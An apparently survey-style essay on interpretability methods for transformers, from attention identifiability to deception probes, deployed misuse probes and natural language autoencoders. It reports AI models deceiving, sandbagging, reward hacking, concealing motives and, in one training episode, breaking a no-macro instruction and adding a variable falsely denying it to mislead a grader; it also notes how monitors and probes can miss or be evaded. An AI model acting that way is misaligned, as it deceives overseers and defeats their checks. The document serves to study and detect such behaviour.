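Even when an analyst records attention weights exactly, the weights may not show what the output depended on. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) proved this for texts with more tokens than the head width d. For a text of n tokens, a head's output is AT, where A contains the attention weights and each row of T is one token's value vector after the head maps it back to the residual stream. Each value vector has d entries, so T has rank at most d.

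When n is larger than d, the rows of T can't all be independent. There are at least n − d independent vectors u for which uT = 0, and adding any of them to a row of A leaves the output unchanged. For the new row to be a valid set of attention weights, it must still sum to 1, so the entries of u must sum to zero. That is one more condition, which leaves at least

n − d − 1

independent directions. The new weights must not be negative either, but softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 directions in which a token's attention weights can change without affecting the head's output.

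Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Here n = 3 and d = 1, so n − d − 1 = 1, and the attention weights can change along one direction, (1, −2, 1), without changing their sum or the output. The weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give an output of 2. An analyst would conclude from the first set that the middle token matters most and from the second that it doesn't matter. A softmax can't produce a weight of exactly 0, but it can produce (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), which also gives 2 and puts almost no weight on the middle token.

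Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, calling the rest effective attention. In BERT, it was identical to raw attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as texts grew longer. Raw attention in the middle layers peaked at the marker that separates sentences, but effective attention did not. Attention sinks should behave similarly, because if a token's value vector is zero, all the attention it receives lies in the null space.

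Effective attention isn't easy to interpret either. In the three-token example, both sets of weights become (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers don't sum to 1, and the third token scores highest only because its value is the largest.

### Replies to the ambiguity argument

The model must also be able to produce the alternative weights. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out that attention scores are products of queries and keys, so the rank of the score matrix can't exceed the width of a key, usually 64. They constructed 1,000 alternative weight matrices for each of a set of film reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. Every alternative required a full-rank score matrix, which the head could not produce.

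Attention weights are therefore more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had argued, but Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights still aren't unique. Constructing alternative weights at random could easily miss the ones a head can produce. If the keys stay fixed, a token's weights can change only through the 64 numbers in its query. Keeping the output the same imposes 64 conditions on those numbers, so the weights generally can't change gradually without changing the output. Part of the actual weights still has no effect on the output.

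Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest giving value vectors at least as many entries as the longest text has tokens. In one-layer models with keys of width 64, this raised accuracy on all ten classification tasks, though the extra parameters may explain the gain. The change is impractical for long contexts, since a text of 100,000 tokens would require value vectors with 100,000 entries.

*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) defends attention as an explanation. Its efficient attention resembles effective attention but keeps the sum of the weights at 1. In the three-token example, both sets of weights become (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Efficient weights can be negative, though the paper claims they never are. For the same values, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

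The experiments used small non-transformer models with one attention layer between two other networks. Replacing attention with its efficient version changed predictions by 0.002 to 0.005 on average, measured as a distance between probability distributions. Substituting efficient weights derived from a very different pattern changed them by 0.06 to 0.18. This confirms that the part of attention kept in the efficient version affects the output, which follows from how that part is defined.

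Removing the null-space component of the attention weights also discards information about how the output would change if a token's value changed. Suppose the middle token's value changes from 2 to 5 while the attention weights stay fixed. With weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), the output rises from 2 to 3.5, and with (0.5, 0, 0.5) it stays at 2. The effective weights wrongly predict a rise to 3 in both cases. The raw weights predict the correct output in each case, although they can't be determined from the current output. They don't show how attention would shift if the token's key changed too.

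### Whether mixing hides the work of individual heads

Cirrincione argues that once a layer adds up its heads' contributions, no later linear map can recover any one of them. He counts 704 unknown numbers per token in BERT, 64 from each of the other 11 heads.

The claim is too strong for someone who knows the model's weights. BERT's 12 heads have 768 dimensions in total, the same as the residual stream, so the output matrix is square and generally invertible. Cirrincione grants that when the matrix is invertible, the map from the heads' outputs to their sum is one-to-one. Suppose two heads produce a and b, and the layer's output is (a + b, b). From the output (5, 2), an inspector can work out that b is 2 and a is 3.

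The heads' contributions become ambiguous if the inspector has only the residual stream, where the heads' outputs are summed with those of earlier layers. Recording each head's output before the addition avoids the problem.

Cirrincione tested a different ambiguity numerically by multiplying each head's value matrix by an invertible matrix and its output matrix by the inverse. The layer's output stayed the same up to rounding error, so the individual coordinates inside a head have no fixed meaning. But each head's contribution to the residual stream also stays the same under this change, so the test doesn't show that contributions are ambiguous.

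Even exact contributions can be awkward to interpret. If one head adds 5 to the score of an answer and another subtracts 4, the attribution lists two large effects, although together they raise the score by only 1.

### Checking an attribution of a model's reasoning

Suppose a prompt includes a sentence saying that the conversation is a test, the model refuses a request, and an analyst wants to know whether that sentence caused the refusal. A converged relevance map would give the sentence almost the same score for refusing as for complying. A high attention weight on the sentence might have no effect on the output. A low weight wouldn't rule out influence, because an earlier layer could have copied the sentence's content into another token's vector. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT, a token's contribution to its own vector declined with depth, although it usually remained the largest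 single contribution.

The easiest check is to change the target output and compare the explanations. Raw attention and rollout always fail, because they are computed without the output being explained. For other methods, similar maps suggest a fault but don't prove one, since refusing and complying may depend on the same words. Starting the backward pass from random vectors is a clearer test, because unrelated vectors shouldn't produce the same map.

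An analyst can also explain the difference between two tokens' scores, as *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) does for cases where a model answered wrongly. In Qwen3-0.6B, the last token's average relevance to this difference grew from 0.66 at the embeddings to 18.85 at the final layer. A contrast helps isolate what favoured one answer over another only if the backward rule hasn't already made the explanations of the two answers nearly identical.

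Randomising weights tests whether an explanation depends on what the later layers learned. The result can vary with the kind of change, as Zheng and colleagues' deletions showed, so more than one kind is worth trying. This test can't reveal ambiguous attention weights, because those weights would change along with the parameters whether or not they affected the output.

An analyst can add a null-space vector to the recorded attention weights and confirm that the output stays the same. If a weight can change greatly without changing the output, its size is weak evidence of how much the token contributes to that output. The analyst can then edit the token's value vector to test whether the output depends on the token's content.

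The most direct way to check the example is to remove the sentence about testing, or replace it with a neutral one of similar length, and see whether the model still refuses. Replacing the sentence is less likely than deleting it to create an unusual prompt. But if another part of the prompt also suggests a test, removing either clue alone may change nothing, so the analyst should also remove both together.

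## Probes for deception and other safety-relevant reasoning

Removing a sentence from a prompt can show whether it caused a refusal, but only if the analyst already suspects that sentence. Deception probes, which are linear probes trained on honest and deceptive responses, score every new response without requiring such a suspicion. They often do well on examples like those they were trained on but fail on others. Recent experiments indicate that these failures come mainly from the training data. Geometry also matters because it influences which of several cues a probe relies on.

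### Training and scoring a deception probe

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained several deception probes and tested them in situations where a language model has a reason to deceive. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, use four of their datasets:

- Roleplaying: the model has an opportunity to lie in a simple scenario.
- Insider Trading Report: the model acts as a trader and decides whether to report honestly that it used insider information.
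- Insider Trading Confirm: the model has hidden its use of insider information, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none.
- Sandbagging: instructions tell the model to underperform deliberately on some tasks and behave normally on others.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If three deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the deceptive response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every honest response scores higher than every deceptive one. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise.

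### A signal that the probe missed

Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on the role-play data and tested it on the other three datasets. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged the residual stream at layer 15 over the tokens of each response. GPT-4o labelled the responses. After they dropped the ambiguous ones, 231 role-play examples remained, 172 of them deceptive. They standardised each coordinate and computed the 100 leading principal components of the role-play vectors.

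| Test set | Role-play probe | Probe trained on the test set | Components found by search | Their median rank by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 | 15 | 62 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 | 8 | 71 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 14 | 46 |

The role-play probe used the full vectors. The probes in the next column used only the 100 role-play components and were cross-validated on responses they had not been trained on. They did much better than the role-play probe, so those components contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses in every dataset. The role-play probe had learned a direction that didn't generalize. However, a probe trained on insider-trading reports may rely on wording typical of those reports, so its high score doesn't prove that it detects deception.

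A search for components that transfer gives better evidence that the datasets share something. Yoo and Skapars started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved AUROC on the test set, while learning the probe's weights only from the role-play data. On average, 8 to 15 components were enough. AUROC rose to 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on those datasets. The search used labelled examples from the test set, so these scores are an upper limit on what selection can achieve, and the method wouldn't help with an unfamiliar kind of deception.

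Three simpler ways of choosing components did not match the search. Choosing the components with the most variance worked only on Insider Trading Confirm, where the original probe already did well. Choosing those that contributed most to the role-play probe's score did no better than the original probe. Choosing those that best separated the test set's classes worked on Insider Trading Report but fell below chance on Sandbagging. The below-chance result is probably because a component can separate the classes in opposite directions in the two datasets, so weights learned from role-play shift the scores in the wrong direction.

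Yoo and Skapars next tried choosing components by their meaning. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in two separate runs. A probe on those 19 reached 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, closing 78 per cent of the gap between the original probe and the search. On Sandbagging it reached only 0.662, closing 25 per cent of the gap.

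The descriptions may matter less than these results suggest. One component that transferred contrasted denying or deflecting with providing details, and it scored 6. The component that contributed most to the role-play probe contrasted denying or deflecting with admitting, and it scored 3. The 19 chosen components beat both the 19 with the most variance and the remaining 81, but Yoo and Skapars didn't compare them with random sets of 19. A random set would also leave out most of the leading components, and that alone might improve transfer.

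The study covers one model, one layer and one source of training data. Yoo and Skapars also didn't remove or change any component while the model was running, so the results don't show that the model uses these components when it deceives.

### How much of the failure is geometric

A shared offset can't explain the low AUROCs. If every vector in a new dataset shifts by the same amount, a linear probe's scores all shift equally and their ranking stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. But a monitor with a fixed threshold might then flag everything or nothing.

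Concentrated variance is a more plausible contributor. Yoo and Skapars trained the role-play probe on 231 examples in 4,096 dimensions and penalised large weights. Both the small sample and the penalty favour high-variance directions. The 15 components that contributed most to the probe's score had a median variance rank of 8, and 8 of them were among the top ten.

The components that transferred don't seem to have especially low variance, however. The searches on the full test sets selected 35 components, counting repeats, and 3 of them were among the first ten. A random draw of 35 from the 100 would include 3.5 of the first ten on average. The median ranks of 62, 71 and 46 are also about what chance would produce. Ranks this low are imprecise, because 231 responses are too few to estimate the weaker components well. The better conclusion is that the role-play probe was biased towards high-variance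 directions, and the useful ones could be anywhere in the ranking. Repeating the experiment with all components scaled to equal variance, and with several penalty strengths, would show how much the penalty contributed.

### Cues that agree with truth during training

A probe can also fail because truth and some other property vary together in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Three language models answered about 100 factual questions per persona, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, giving 8,916 responses after human review. The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as an ordinary assistant, even if the persona would believe it.

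In these data, a probe could identify the false answers from the system prompt alone, because only the personas give false ones. The researchers therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the persona's prompt. In another test, they made truth conflict with obedience. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. A value of 1 means the probe always ranks true answers above false ones.

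| Training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
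| The same, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.032 means that in 97 per cent of pairs the probe rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. The probe therefore detected a clear signal, but one closer to compliance than to truth.

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because both probes use the same kind of classifier and read the same token at the end of the response. The new probe's training data added one more topic and a set of yes/no questions whose system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since those questions trained it to separate truth from compliance. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 under the persona prompts is stronger evidence because the training data contained no such personas.

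Other confounders probably remain. Von Klinski and colleagues ran similar tests for two other cues: how likely the model was to produce an answer and what a persona privately believed. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 under the persona prompts.

A small example shows how geometry and training data can together mislead a probe. Suppose truth and compliance are each +1 or −1 and always agree in the training data. One coordinate of the vector is 3 × compliance and another is truth. A probe with weights a and b gives every training example the right score if 3a + b = 1, and the smallest such weights are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Compliance supplies nine-tenths of that score. A true answer that breaks an instruction scores −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so the probe classifies it as false.

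Rescaling the coordinates to equal size makes each contribution one half, so the same answer scores zero, which is better but still no use for detecting lies. If the training data also includes true answers that break instructions, −3a + b must equal 1 as well, so a = 0 and b = 1. The relative size of the two signals therefore determines which one a probe relies on more when they agree, but a probe can learn to distinguish them only from examples where they disagree.

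### Whether safety-relevant features are faint

More worryingly, the features most relevant to safety may have unusually low variance. In the small networks that Lampinen and colleagues studied, features that were rare, complex or learned late tended to have less variance than others of equal importance. Deception could be all three. It is presumably rare in ordinary use, and it depends on a relation between what a model represents as true and what it outputs, which is more complex than a topic or a tone. A model might also acquire it late, for instance during reinforcement learning. If features for deception do have low variance, principal components, sparse autoencoders and penalised probes would all tend to miss them.

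This is an inference from small networks to large ones, and each step could fail. Pretraining data contains many stories about liars, so language models may learn to represent deception early. Yoo and Skapars' results don't settle the matter either. Deceptive responses made up 74 per cent of their role-play data, so rarity could not have reduced the variance there.

Some safety-relevant traits correspond to large differences in a model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three language models play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and averaged the activations over each role's responses. Only 4 to 19 principal components, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variance between roles. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling the helpful assistant that developers train the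 models to be. The ordinary assistant lay close to the assistant-like end.

Averaging over 1,200 responses per role removes most of the variation that comes from content, so roles unsurprisingly dominate what is left. In a second measurement that avoids this problem, the components of this persona space accounted for 19 to 34 per cent of all activation variance in ordinary chat responses. That figure covers the whole space, not just the assistant axis, and topic or style may also vary along the same directions.

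When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the assistant end of the axis, the models became more willing to adopt other identities. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted along the axis and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range along the axis mitigated this. The main persona components were nearly identical in Gemma 2 27B before and after it was trained as an assistant, which counts against the idea that such features always arise late in training.

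These findings refute the general claim that safety-relevant features are faint, but some of them may still be. For example, a model that lies while remaining a polite, competent assistant might hardly move along this axis. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that when models reward hack, or earn a high score by gaming the grading instead of doing the task, they produce a clear internal signal that probes can detect in real time. This doesn't show that the signal has high variance, because probes can also detect signals with little variance.

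A direct test would need to measure the variance between deceptive and honest responses in ordinary use and compare it with the variance from a harmless property that is equally rare and complex. Without this comparison, low variance might only reflect how rarely deception occurs. The test would also need to check that changing the vector along the deceptive direction changes the model's output.

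### Probes in deployed monitoring

Developers already use probes to monitor live systems, mostly for misuse by users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. They add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

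Long inputs were the main difficulty in this work. A standard probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +0.1 and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 20,000 tokens, the average is −0.99 and it doesn't. The harmful tokens' vectors are equally readable in both cases, so the signal is lost in the probe's averaging rather than in the model's representation.

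Kramár and colleagues replace the average with a maximum:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j is a small network's transformation of token j's activation, v_h is a learned direction, and the sum runs over several directions. In the example, the maximum is +10 regardless of prompt length. Another version first averages over windows of ten tokens, so a single stray token counts for less. These designs let the researchers train on short prompts and still handle long ones. Training directly on long prompts cost more than ten times as much and gave similar results.

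The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The two can also be combined, so that the probe classifies the clear cases and passes those with intermediate scores to the language model. Sending 8 per cent of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

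The probes needed varied training data as well as a better architecture, and attackers can still adapt their prompts to evade them. Their success is also weak evidence that probes can detect deception, because reliable labels for deception are much harder to get. People can usually judge from the text whether a prompt asks for help with an attack, but whether a response is deceptive depends partly on what the model represents as true.

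### Translating activations into text

A probe can only detect a property chosen in advance. Tools that translate activations into text don't have this limit, and the need for them is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work with near-term safety uses, partly because models now do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

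Anthropic's main published method uses two language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training minimises

E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the vector scaled to length 1, V writes the description and R turns it back into a vector. The descriptions preserve enough to recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

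In one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a piece of code. It used one anyway and added a variable stating that it hadn't. The translated activations described this variable as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output did not mention this purpose.

The method also detects when a model represents a situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated 50 random tokens from each response of Claude Opus 4.6 and counted a response as aware if any of the translations mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5 per cent of responses were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 4 per cent in real coding sessions. Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the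 model towards representing a test and tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic.

They also found causal evidence in a simpler case. A system prompt told the model that even numbers earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while a random change had less effect.

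Individual statements in the translations are unreliable. Many mention details that aren't in the text, such as a particular king when the text is only about his dynasty. Statements about general themes and statements that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often correct. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that the training objective doesn't require descriptions to be readable or accurate, only useful for reconstruction.

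That objective also means the method can miss features that account for little of the variance. A description that recovers 80 per cent of the variance can omit a feature with 1 per cent of it and score almost as well. The researchers measure variance around the mean vector, so a shared offset can't inflate the score, but concentrated variance can. If two components held 98 per cent of the variance, a description of those two alone would score 0.98.

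However, low variance doesn't always prevent detection. In an audit of a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that rewards its answers, sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The translations did reveal it, although both tools had trained only on generic text. This may be partly because the translator started as a copy of the audited model and so already contained knowledge of those flaws. But translators trained on a later layer mentioned only the habits, which suggests that the vectors mattered too. An auditor who picks the wrong layer can therefore miss the cause.

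The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that produces individual words instead of full descriptions. Like the logit lens, it applies one linear map per layer, but it computes that map by averaging derivatives over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens have derivatives so noisy that they corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a map to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

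The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly because of the concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less.
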